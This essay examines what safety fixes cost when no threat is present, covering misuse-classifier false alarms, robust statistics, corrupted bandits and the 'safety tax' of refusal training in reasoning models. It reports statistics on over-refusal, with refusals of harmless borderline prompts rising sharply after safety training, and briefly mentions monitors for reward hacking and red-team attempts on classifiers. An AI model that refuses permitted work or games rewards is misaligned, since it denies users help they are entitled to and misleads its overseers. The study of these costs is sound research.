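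The false-alarm rate in this traffic is at most 0.05%, because that figure also includes requests that the system was right to refuse. At that rate, the system in the earlier example would block at most 500 harmless requests per million instead of 5,000. The protection also improved. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to break through, testers found one serious weakness and no single method that worked on all eight target questions.

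A detector with a low overall false-alarm rate can still have a high rate for some users. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If 1% of requests concern chemistry or biology and all the false alarms fall on them, an overall false-alarm rate of 0.05% would be a 5% rate for the users making those requests.

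Google's probes for its Gemini models use a similar cascade. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set two thresholds and send exchanges that score between them to a language model that needs more compute than the probe. Widening the gap between the thresholds sends more exchanges to that model and so uses more compute. The probes' training and test data include harmless requests that tend to set off false alarms, so the designers can measure errors where they are most likely.

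### Benchmarks of wrongly refused requests

XSTest and OR-Bench, the two sets of borderline prompts mentioned earlier, serve the same purpose for chatbots. A typical question is how to kill a process on a computer. Because the prompts are difficult by design, chatbots refuse them far more often than they refuse prompts in ordinary use.

The 9.5-point rise in Llama-3-8B's refusals on OR-Bench after latent adversarial training can't be compared directly with a classifier's 0.05%, because the two figures have different denominators. If one real request in 200 resembles an OR-Bench prompt, 9.5 more refusals per 100 such prompts raise the overall refusal rate by about 0.05 percentage points. A developer needs to know how common borderline requests are before using a benchmark to estimate how many extra refusals a fix will cause.

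The benchmark also has to match the detector. A classifier that looks only for weapons may never fire on a question about killing a computer process, so a perfect score on such questions wouldn't show how it treats a chemistry student's questions. Harmless questions from chemists and biologists would be a better test. Random traffic shows how often users meet a refusal, but at a rate of 0.05%, about 20,000 requests produce only ten refusals, too few to tell which users the false alarms affect.

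## Limits when the size of the threat is unknown

A detector that flags 0.05% of requests does a little harm even when the threat is absent, and someone has to choose its threshold. An ideal fix would do no harm when the threat is absent, work well when it is present, and not require anyone to know which is the case. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied whether a method can have all three properties in problems simple enough for proofs. In some of these problems no method does, but in others one comes close.

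### Correcting a bias only if it looks large

Suppose a lab fears that its automatic grader scores every answer too high or too low by a constant amount $b$. The lab compares the grader's scores with trusted scores on $n=100$ answers. The differences have a variance of 1, so their average $\bar y$ estimates the bias with a standard error of 0.1. If the lab always subtracts $\bar y$ from the grader's scores, the square of the remaining bias, multiplied by $n$, averages 1 whatever $b$ is. If the lab never corrects the scores, this figure is $nb^2$, which is zero when the grader is unbiased.

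The statistician Joseph Hodges devised a rule that seems to combine the advantages of both. The lab subtracts $\bar y$ only if its size exceeds $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.316 for 100 answers. With an unbiased grader, $\bar y$ passes that threshold about once in 640 tries. The table compares the rule with a lower threshold, set at the usual 5% significance level, and with a smoother rule that moves $\bar y$ towards zero by 0.1 and subtracts what is left. Each figure is $n$ times the average squared error:

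| True bias | Never correct | Always correct | Correct above 0.316 | Correct above 0.196 | Subtract the excess over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 1 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 1 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Hodges' rule does almost no harm when there is no bias, and it works well against a large one. At a bias of 0.3, however, $\bar y$ falls below the threshold 56% of the time, and the lab then leaves the whole bias in place.

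More data makes this worse relative to always correcting. With 10,000 answers the threshold is 0.1, and at a bias of about 0.09 the squared error is 69 times that of always correcting. The worst-case squared error still falls, from 0.056 with 100 answers to 0.007 with 10,000, but for a lab that always corrects, it falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

*Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator* (Leeb and Pötscher, 2007) proves that a cleverer rule of the same kind would not help. The theorem covers every rule whose probability of reporting exactly zero, when the true value is zero, approaches 1 as the data grow. For all such rules, the worst-case squared error multiplied by $n$ grows without limit.

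Suppose the bias is $s/\sqrt n$. It then shifts $\bar y$ by $s$ standard errors at every sample size, so collecting more answers doesn't make the bias easier to distinguish from zero. Any event that becomes vanishingly rare when there is no bias must therefore also become vanishingly rare under this bias. Corrections are such events, so the rule almost always leaves the bias uncorrected when $n$ is large. As $n$ grows, $n$ times the squared error approaches $s^2$, which has no upper limit because $s$ can be any number.

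Leeb and Pötscher point out that the harm occurs close to zero, where one might have expected the rule to help most. Gervini and Yohai's fully efficient robust regression is limited by a similar effect, because a few outliers can be mistaken for chance variation and the rising cut-off allows them to be increasingly extreme.

### Accepting a moderate premium

The table's last column suggests a compromise. The smoother rule has a lower error than the 5% test both at zero bias and in the worst case, where its error is 2.0 and the test's is about 2.5. To achieve this, it accepts a more than negligible increase in error at zero bias compared with using no safeguard.

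Economists often have to choose between a precise estimate that may be biased and a noisier one that is unbiased. *Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2023) works out the best compromise between the two. In its main example, the precise estimate is that an additional newspaper raised voter turnout by 0.26 percentage points (standard error 0.09), and the noisier estimate is 0.43 (standard error 0.14). If we treat the precise estimate as the baseline and the noisier one as the fix, using the fix when there is no bias raises the mean squared error by about 145%.

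The usual practice, called pretesting, is to use the precise estimate unless it differs significantly from the noisier one. Armstrong and colleagues compare pretesting with an oracle, an imaginary analyst who knows how large the bias could be and combines the two estimates accordingly. When the true bias is close to the test's cut-off, pretesting has a mean squared error 118% above the oracle's and 75% above the noisier estimate's.

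The best possible rule's error is never more than 44% above the oracle's, and a much simpler rule stays within 46%. The simpler rule shrinks the measured bias by 0.64 standard errors and corrects for the rest, which gives an estimate of 0.36 in the newspaper example. When there is no bias, both rules have an error about 45% above the oracle's, less than a third of the excess from always using the noisier estimate. When the bias is very large, their error is up to 39% higher than that of the noisier estimate.

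This approach works less well when the baseline is far more precise than the fix. Even the best rule then performs much worse than the oracle, because it relies heavily on the baseline in case there is no bias. Armstrong and colleagues suggest capping the worst-case error, for instance at 50% above that of the fix. They find that the cap still allows large gains when the bias is small.

### Robust estimates that no one can certify

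Outliers raise the same difficulty. In Huber's contamination model, a share $\varepsilon$ of the readings comes from an arbitrary distribution, and the rest are Gaussian with unknown mean $\theta$ and a variance of 1. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give a bound for the sample median that holds with 95% probability when $\varepsilon$ and $1/\sqrt n$ are small:

$$|\text{median}-\theta|\ \le\ 2.57\left(\frac{1.36}{\sqrt n}+\varepsilon\right)$$

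No estimator can improve on the rate $1/\sqrt n+\varepsilon$, even if it knows $\varepsilon$. The median reaches that rate without knowing $\varepsilon$, so its error shrinks without any adjustment when the data are clean. But the rate ignores constant factors, and on clean Gaussian data the median's variance is 57% higher than the average's.

Many other robust estimators need to know $\varepsilon$, and for these Luo and Gao point to Lepski's method and to the general conversion in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*. In its standard form, Lepski's method runs the estimator once for each candidate value of $\varepsilon$. It then picks the smallest candidate whose estimate agrees, within the error bounds, with the estimates for all larger candidates. The estimates for the true $\varepsilon$ and for every larger candidate lie within their error bounds of the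 truth, so they agree with one another. The method therefore never picks a value above the true $\varepsilon$, and the estimate it picks must agree with the one for the true $\varepsilon$. The final error is at most three times the bound when $\varepsilon$ is known.

Experiments also suggest that the assumed share of corrupt data often matters little. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the true share at 20% and varied the assumed share from 1% to 46%. Most estimators performed almost identically across that range, but one, PGD, did worse when the assumed share was too low. Because 20% of the data was corrupt in every run, the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the estimators lose on clean data.

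Confidence intervals are very different, because the median's error bound contains $\varepsilon$, and an analyst who doesn't know $\varepsilon$ cannot calculate the bound. The analyst cannot estimate $\varepsilon$ from the data either, because the contaminating distribution may be anything, including one that makes the contamination indistinguishable from the clean data.

For a million clean readings from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the ordinary 95% confidence interval for the mean is ±0.002. An interval that stays valid under 5% contamination must usually include both 0.01 and −0.01, even on these clean readings. This is because an adversary who controls 5% of the readings can make data with a true mean of 0.01 look almost the same as clean data with a mean of 0. A Gaussian curve with mean 0.01, scaled down to 95% of its height, lies below the mean-0 curve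 everywhere up to 5.1 standard deviations, and the adversary's readings can fill the gap. The mixture then differs from clean data only beyond that point, where a million readings usually contain no values. By symmetry, the same argument applies to −0.01.

Luo and Gao prove that the shortest interval valid for every share up to 5% has a length proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$$

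At $\varepsilon=0$ only the first term remains. An analyst with 1,000 readings needs 4,000 to halve an ordinary interval, but a trillion to halve this term. The data contain no contamination, so the extra readings are needed only because the analyst suspects it.

They also construct an interval with this length, up to a constant factor, by combining bounds from quantiles at many levels. Because the constant is large, their formula gives about ±0.45 on a million clean readings, while an analyst who assumes the full 5% and widens an interval around the median to allow for it gets about ±0.07. The adaptive interval would become shorter than the analyst's only at sample sizes no one could collect, so its value is in showing which rate is possible.

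Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extend the result to $d$ measurements per reading. Efficient algorithms can estimate the mean at the best rate, $\sqrt{d/n}+\varepsilon$, without knowing $\varepsilon$. The best confidence set has a diameter of order $1/\sqrt{\log(n/d)}+1/\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, but computing it is infeasible. Their practical algorithm adds a term $1/\sqrt m$ to the diameter, and the samples and steps it needs grow like $d$ to a power proportional to $m$. They prove that a broad class of algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, cannot do substantially better.

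Knowing more about how the contamination arises can reduce the penalty. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, assume that contamination enters before measurement, as when the wrong cells get into a sample but the laboratory measures every cell properly. All readings then contain the same Gaussian noise, which the adversary cannot shape. On clean data the best interval shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, which is slower than $n^{-1/2}$ but far faster than $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. If the size of the noise is also unknown, the rate is no better than $n^{-1/8}$. The analyst has to commit to this assumption in advance, because an interval valid under Huber's model cannot shrink at the faster rate even when the milder model is true.

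### Bandits with an unknown amount of corruption

A learner that keeps collecting data has more chances to recover from mistakes. In a multi-armed bandit problem, it repeatedly chooses among $K$ options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Its *regret* is the reward it loses over $T$ rounds by not always choosing the best arm. If the average reward per round of arm $a$ is $\Delta_a$ lower than that of the best arm, good ordinary algorithms have regret of order $\sum_a \log T/\Delta_a$.

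*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) considers an adversary who alters the rewards, as when bots click on advertisements. The corruption $C$ is the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, summed over all rounds. An ordinary algorithm tries each arm in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse. The adversary can make it drop the best arm by corrupting a number of early rounds proportional to $\log T$.

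Given an upper bound on $C$, the learner can widen its confidence intervals and drop arms more slowly. But this over-corrects when there is no corruption, because the regret still grows with the assumed bound.

Lykouris and colleagues avoid this by running many copies of the algorithm, called layers. In each round, the learner picks layer $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and only that layer acts and learns. With a million rounds there are about 20 layers. If the total corruption is 100, layer 7 takes part in one round in 128 and sees less than one unit of corruption on average, so it learns almost as if the rewards were clean. Faster layers may make mistakes, but when a slower layer drops an arm, all the faster ones must drop it too. The learner thus acts quickly on clean data and corrects itself later if necessary. With probability $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of order

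$$\sum_a \frac{KC\log(KT/\delta)+\log T}{\Delta_a}\,\log(KT/\delta)$$

At $C=0$, this bound is roughly $\log T$ times the ordinary one. If the corruption is known to be either zero or a given $C$, two layers are enough and the extra factor disappears.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replace the product of $C$ and $1/\Delta_a$ with a sum:

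$$KC+\sum_a\frac{\log T}{\Delta_a}\,\log\!\Big(\frac{K}{\delta}\log T\Big)$$

Their algorithm works in periods of increasing length. It never drops an arm permanently but tries apparently bad ones less often, and it uses only the previous period's results, so old corruption loses its influence. With ten arms and a million rounds, a total corruption $C$ of about 300 adds regret at most on the order of what an ordinary learner would incur on the hardest clean problems. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes regret of this form, a clean-data term plus a term proportional to $C$, as the standard benchmark for these algorithms.

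Constants matter here too. With the proof's settings and a 5% failure probability, the algorithm tries each of the ten arms about 10,600 times in its first period. Together, these trials take up more than a tenth of the million rounds, even if one arm is obviously best from the start. A practical version would need smaller constants, which the proof would not cover.

Lykouris and colleagues prove that any algorithm with the ordinary logarithmic regret on clean data must have regret at least proportional to $C$ on some corrupted problems. On clean data, such an algorithm rarely tries the worse arm, and hardly tests it at all during one long stretch. If the adversary makes the best arm look worse before this stretch, the learner has little chance to discover the mistake.

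### When the adversary sees the choice

The layered method works because the adversary must alter rewards before it knows which arm the learner will draw. If the adversary can wait until after the draw, it can save its whole budget for the rounds in which the learner makes a rare choice, and random sampling no longer dilutes the corruption.

*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) describes a limit for linear bandits, where the average reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the chosen action. Suppose an algorithm that doesn't know $C$ has regret of at most $R$ on every clean problem, with $R$ growing more slowly than $T$. An adversary that sees each choice can then force regret proportional to $T$ with corruption of order only $R/d$, so less corruption is needed to defeat an algorithm that does better on clean data.

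According to the paper, overestimating $C$ keeps the guarantee valid but can increase the regret bound. Against weaker adversaries, other methods can remove the need to know $C$. The near-optimal algorithm in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) is designed for an adversary that sees each choice, and it assumes a known limit on $C$.

### Trusting a prediction that may be wrong

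In other problems, the decision-maker receives a forecast and doesn't know how far to trust it. In the standard example, ski rental, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for $B$, without knowing how long the season will last. Renting for $B-1$ days and then buying never costs more than twice what the skier would have paid had they known the season's length, and no deterministic rule without a forecast has a better guarantee.

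In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) add a forecast of the season's length and a parameter $s$ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is at least $B$ days, the skier buys on day $sB$, and otherwise on day $B/s$, rounded up in both cases. The skier pays at most $1+s$ times the cost under perfect foresight if the forecast is right, and at most $1+1/s$ times that cost if it is wrong. These guarantees are called *consistency* and *robustness*, respectively.

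Suppose skis cost 100 and $s=0.2$. After a correct forecast of a long season, the skier rents for 19 days, then buys, and pays 119 instead of 100. If the season ends on day 20, however, the skier has still paid 119 when renting would have cost 20. Other values of $s$ give:

| $s$ | Cost ratio if the forecast is right | Cost ratio if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | at most 1.1 | at most 11 |
| 0.2 | at most 1.2 | at most 6 |
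| 0.5 | at most 1.5 | at most 3 |
| 1 | at most 2 | at most 2 |

Following the forecast blindly adds no cost when the forecast is right, but the added cost can be arbitrarily large when the forecast predicts a short season and the season turns out long. As $s$ falls towards zero, the extra cost of distrusting a correct forecast disappears, but there is no longer a limit on the loss from a wrong one.

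Wei and Zhang (2020) prove in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* that no deterministic rule does better when $B$ is large. To pay at most $1+s$ times the minimum after a correct forecast of a very long season, the skier must buy by about day $sB$. If the season ends that day, the skier has paid about $B+sB$ instead of $sB$, which is $1+1/s$ times as much. Choosing the day at random lowers both ratios. At $s=0.5$, they fall from 1.5 and 3 to about 1.27 and 2.54, and Wei and Zhang prove that this trade-off is also the best possible for large $B$.

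The trade-off is more severe in some problems than in others. Wei and Zhang also study how to schedule several jobs of unknown length on one computer to minimize total waiting time. With two jobs, a schedule can be optimal when the forecasts are right and have at most twice the optimal total waiting time when they are wrong. For $n$ jobs, the corresponding limit is $n$ times the optimum. Any schedule that never leaves the computer idle meets this limit, so the guarantee offers little protection when there are many jobs.

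A method can also have good guarantees at the two extremes but do badly between them, as Hodges' rule does. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) calls an algorithm brittle if an arbitrarily small error in the forecast can move its performance from the best guarantee to the worst. In some problems, an algorithm can avoid brittleness only with a worse trade-off between the guarantees at the two extremes. The ski-rental rule is not brittle, since its cost rises gradually with the forecast's error until it reaches the limit.

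### What separates the cases

A fix can adapt to an unknown threat when any threat large enough to do serious harm can be detected in time. Contamination too slight to notice moves the median by about as much as chance does, so it doesn't worsen the median's rate. A bias of a few standard errors is also hard to notice, but it is several times larger than the error of always correcting. Whether that matters depends on how much bias is tolerable. For example, a lab that can tolerate a bias of 0.3 in its grader loses nothing important by using Hodges' rule.

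The limits also depend on the task, because an estimate only has to be accurate under the actual conditions, while a confidence interval has to allow for all conditions that could have produced the same data. It also helps if the learner can correct earlier decisions. A bandit learner can return to an arm it had neglected, provided it kept trying that arm occasionally, but in the ski-rental problem the decision to buy is final. Finally, random choices protect a learner only if the adversary has to act before seeing them.

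However, knowing the size of the threat does not always prevent a loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Tsipras and colleagues construct a task in which no classifier does well on both clean and attacked inputs, even if its designer knows the attack radius exactly.

### What carries over to neural networks

Some of these results apply directly to steps in training a language model. For example, a developer is pretesting if they measure a checker's error rate on a calibration sample and correct the rewards only if the rate looks significant. When the sample is large, the calculation for the biased grader describes the error in the estimated rate. It does not describe how that error affects the finished model, because the effect depends on everything else in the training run.

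When honest disagreement and labelling mistakes produce the same labels, no learner can distinguish them using those labels alone, so a larger neural network would not help. Repeated labels from the same person or an independent check might help.

Impossibility results also transfer more easily than guarantees. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows that, with a suitable link between rewards and choices, learning a single answer from human comparisons is exactly a linear bandit with corrupted rewards. Any method guaranteed to perform well on all preference problems must also perform well on this one, so the limits for that bandit problem apply to it. A particular network trained on ordinary data might still do much better than the worst case.

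The guarantees need assumptions that neural networks rarely satisfy. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) proves a regret bound with one term for clean feedback and another that grows with the corruption, as in the best bandit results. But the bound relies on a fixed set of reward features and, in its main form, on knowing how actions change the environment. A language model learns its features during training, so for such a model the layered method is a reason to keep a slow, heavily checked learner alongside a fast one, but no theorem establishes how much corruption the pair would withstand or how much performance it would lose on clean data.

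## Measuring and weighing the cost of an unneeded correction

No theorem gives the premium of a particular fix in a particular neural network, so a developer has to measure it. That takes four kinds of training run: with and without the fix, and with and without the threat. Suppose a team tests a label correction and gets these accuracies:

| | Clean labels | 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
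| Baseline objective | 80% | 60% |
| With the fix | 79% | 75% |

The fix loses 1 point on clean labels and has a net gain of 15 points on flipped labels. A team that tested only on flipped labels would miss the loss. Averaging the two results gives a gain of 7 points, which is correct only if the threat is present half the time. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends testing every combination of the factors, as here, because changing one factor at a time can miss an effect that depends on both.

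Several mistakes can distort the results in the left-hand column. Labels treated as clean may still contain annotators' mistakes. If researchers retune the fix for clean data, they will choose a nearly neutral setting and find that it does almost no harm, although a developer who didn't know the data were clean would have chosen a stronger one. If the fix involves extra fine-tuning, the baseline needs the same amount, because fine-tuning alone can lower performance. Many researchers never test the fix without the threat, and Wong and colleagues omitted this run from their tests of monitors for reward hacking.

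### Why "no significant difference" does not mean no premium

Training the same model again with a different random seed changes its score. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a team trains three models with the fix and three without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then typically extends about 4.5 points to either side of the measured value. Even if the two averages are equal, the fix may be lowering the score by 4 points. A true loss of 1 point would give a significant result less than a tenth of the time. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that with three runs in each group, the Mann–Whitney test, a common rank-based test, cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, so it cannot detect a loss of any size at the usual 5% level.

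Medical researchers handle this problem with non-inferiority trials. Before the trial, they set a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept in return for a new treatment's other benefits, such as safety or a lower price. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* explains that they may call the treatment non-inferior only if the confidence interval stays within that margin. A developer can likewise set a margin of 1 point and require the upper confidence limit on the loss from an unneeded correction to be below it. A small, noisy experiment then fails, even though it would have passed a test that required only "no significant difference".

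If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $m$ the margin, the number of runs needed in each arm is

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{m^2}$$

For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, $z_\alpha=1.645$ and $z_\beta=0.842$. With $\sigma=2$ and $m=1$, the test requires about 50 runs per arm, or 63 at the stricter 2.5% level that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses. Both figures assume that the true premium is zero. If it is half a point, only half the margin remains, and the test at the 5% level requires about 200 runs per arm.

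Published work often uses three seeds, and results can vary between seeds by much more than 2 points. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points in reinforcement learning on small models, which would require about 310 runs per arm. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured a spread of 4.4 points over three runs, which invalidated five conclusions its authors had already written down. In the robot simulations of *CRAX* (2026), three seeds were not enough to rank the methods.

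Doubling the margin divides the number of runs needed by four, and reducing the noise also lowers it. A fix that should never act on clean data can be tested with just two runs, one with the fix and one without. If both runs use the same seed, the same order of examples and deterministic software, they should produce identical parameters, though a match shows only that the fix left training unchanged for that data and seed.

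The test questions also add noise. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two compressed versions of a model on 1,000 school maths problems. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of the problems only one version was right, with the split about even between the two. Singh calculates that at this rate of disagreement, it takes 2,730 problems to show that the versions are within 2 points of each other. That many problems gives an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point loss, but only about a 60% chance of ruling out both a 2-point loss and a 2-point gain, which a claim of equivalence requires. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none came with a numerical margin declared in advance.

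### Tuning with information that developers lack

Researchers often choose a fix's strength by looking at the true reward, as Ono and colleagues did for SignCert-PO. In practice, a developer has only the proxy reward, which may look fine while the model gets worse. In one of Verma's runs, a search agent's reward stayed at 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Only a separate check against known answers revealed the fall, and many tasks don't have them.

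Choosing the best of several settings also makes the fix look better than it is. If five settings are equally good and scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five single runs will be 2.3 points too high on average, which is enough to hide a 2-point drop caused by the fix. A fairer test would be to choose the setting using information a developer would have, tune the baseline just as much, and then run both with new seeds.

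### The alignment tax

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the term as the extra developer time, extra computing or lost performance involved in making sure an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. Developers would have no reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax were zero, and an aligned system would be useless if the tax were at its maximum. The alignment tax is broader than the premium because it includes what developers give up when the threat is real.

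The best-known measurements for reasoning models come from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. One data set, DirectRefusal, paired each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, a sample of SafeChain, had long reasoning. They then tested the models on competition maths (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of maths problems (MATH500), and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new prompts:

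| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model scoring lower on these tests than it had before it learned to reason. None of the test problems was a harmful request, so the entire loss was on problems that didn't need the protection.

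The 7-point loss with SafeChain is less certain. AIME24 counts for a third of the average but has only 30 questions. Three fewer correct answers there account for nearly half of the fall. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that AIME24 scores can vary by up to 15 points between evaluation seeds without retraining. The results also differed between models. SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by only 1 point on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. On another model, LIMO, it lowered accuracy by 8 points and didn't reduce harmful answers at all.

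Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Later work suggests much of the loss came from how they did the safety training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same refusal data but froze the original weights and trained only a small correction to them. With a rank-1 correction, the most restricted possible, three smaller reasoning models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning and kept most of their reasoning ability, though they scored slightly lower on some tests. The method worked less well on models trained to follow instructions rather than to reason.

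Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the data were too unlike the model's own writing, so they had the model rephrase the DirectRefusal examples before training on them. Training on the original examples had cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 57.8% to 18.5%, and training on the rephrased ones cut it to 48.7%. The model's average safety score was 96.3% with the rephrased examples and 99.5% with the originals.

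Other fixes restrict the direction of each training step. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) removes the part of each update that would change the model's internal responses to a sample of ordinary prompts. Most of the score drops in its tests were under 1 point, and the largest was 2.9. The paper describes its error margins as standard deviations over three runs, but on several benchmarks they match the sampling error expected from the number of test questions, so they seem to give little information about how much the score drops vary between training runs.

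In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare the gradient for safety with the gradient for reasoning and, if the two conflict, remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient. They define the safety tax as the fall in reasoning performance, or zero if there is no fall, and write that their method effectively eliminates it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average performance on reasoning and knowledge tests fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, although one of the two coding scores fell by 6 points.

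That definition leaves out refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 4.7% to 22.3% on three sets of borderline prompts even when training included harmless examples. Without those examples, the rate was 47.7%. Judging by its safety scores, the model with the 64.8% average was trained without them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss is unavoidable.

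### A geometric definition

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, tries to derive the tax from a model's internal activations. The theory assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in the space of those activations. Let $v$ be the safety direction, with length 1, and let $P_Cv$ be its projection onto the space that the capability directions span. The tax rate is then

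$$\tau=\|P_C v\|^2$$

If training can shift the activations only by a limited amount, the largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is $\sqrt{1-\tau}$ times the largest gain possible when capabilities may change. With one capability at an angle of 60° to safety, $\tau$ is 0.25, so 87% of the safety gain is available without any loss of capability.

Squaring discards the sign, however. By the same equations, a shift in the safety direction improves a capability at 60° to that direction and harms one at 120°, but both have a tax rate of 0.25. The rate therefore measures how closely safety and a capability are linked, and a developer would also need the sign to predict a loss.

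Young splits the rate into a part that comes from the task and a part that comes from a model's limited room for separate directions. If $m'$ capabilities have no real connection with safety and the activations have $d$ dimensions, the second part is about $m'/d$. For 40 capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1%, and it shrinks in larger models. The first part would remain, and Young expects it to affect persuasive writing and chemistry, where harmful and harmless uses need the same skills. These predictions need experimental tests, and the theory covers only small changes and average behaviour, not attacks.

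### The break-even probability

Let $c$ be a fix's premium, $B$ its net benefit when the threat is present, and $p$ the probability of the threat. The fix improves the average result if $pB>(1-p)c$, which means

$$p>\frac{c}{B+c}$$

For the label correction at the start of this section, the break-even probability is $1/16$, or about 6%. In the earlier image tests, robust self-training lost 4.6 points on clean images and gained 58.2 under attack, so it helps on balance if attackers alter more than about 7% of images. $c$ and $B$ must be in the same units, and this is harder to do when a developer must compare refused homework questions with help given to a poisoner.

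If a fix does little harm when the threat is absent, misjudging the threat's probability $p$ also does little harm. Suppose a fix gains 20 points when the threat is present. A developer estimates $p$ at 30% and uses the fix, but the true probability is 0.5%. If the fix loses 0.2 points when the threat is absent, the mistake lowers the average result by about 0.1 points. If the fix loses 5 points, the mistake lowers the average by about 4.9.

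Small losses add up, though. If each of ten fixes removes 1% of performance and their effects are independent, the model keeps $0.99^{10}$, or 90.4%, of its performance. A team that accepts losses of up to 1 point per fix could approve all ten without noticing the total. The combined protection may still be worthwhile, since ten independent threats with a 5% probability each give a 40% chance that at least one is present. To find out, the team has to run the four-run test on the whole set of fixes, which may also interfere with one another.

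### Choosing when the probability is uncertain

A developer who distrusts any estimate of $p$ can use a rule that depends on it less. Suppose a fix has four possible strengths, with these scores:

| Strength | No threat | Threat | Average if $p=5\%$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 50 | 78.5 | 20 |
| Light | 79 | 62 | 78.2 | 8 |
| Medium | 76 | 68 | 75.6 | 4 |
| Strong | 70 | 70 | 70.0 | 10 |

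Using no fix gives the highest average score. *Minimax* compares options only by their worst scores, so it selects the strong fix, however unlikely the threat is. *Minimax regret* measures how far each score falls below the best one available in the same situation and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest, here the medium fix.

Minimax regret accounts for the premium, but its choice can depend on options that nobody uses. If a fifth strength scores 50 without the threat and 90 with it, the largest regret becomes 22 for the medium fix, 20 for the strong one and 30 for the new one, so the rule switches from medium to strong.

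Hodges and Lehmann's 1952 compromise is to maximise the average result subject to a limit on the worst one. If the developer requires a score of at least 60 in every case, this rule selects the light fix, which scores about 0.4 points lower than no fix on average but 12 points higher in the worst case. The rule still uses an estimate of $p$, but the limit protects the developer if that estimate is badly wrong. Someone has to choose the limit, and that choice can matter as much as the probability.

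### When protection should be permanent

Returning to the baseline objective makes sense only if the baseline is acceptable. The reasoning model in *Safety Tax* gave harmful answers to 60% of the harmful prompts before its safety training. A fix that left training unchanged because the training data looked clean would not remove this behaviour. The developer may still want a fix with fewer side effects, but the correction is needed because the threat is already present.

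Some threats are also hard to detect. If 1,000 tests find no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. Even that limit assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both. A developer who removes protection after a test finds no failure may be relying on a test that could not have found the problem.

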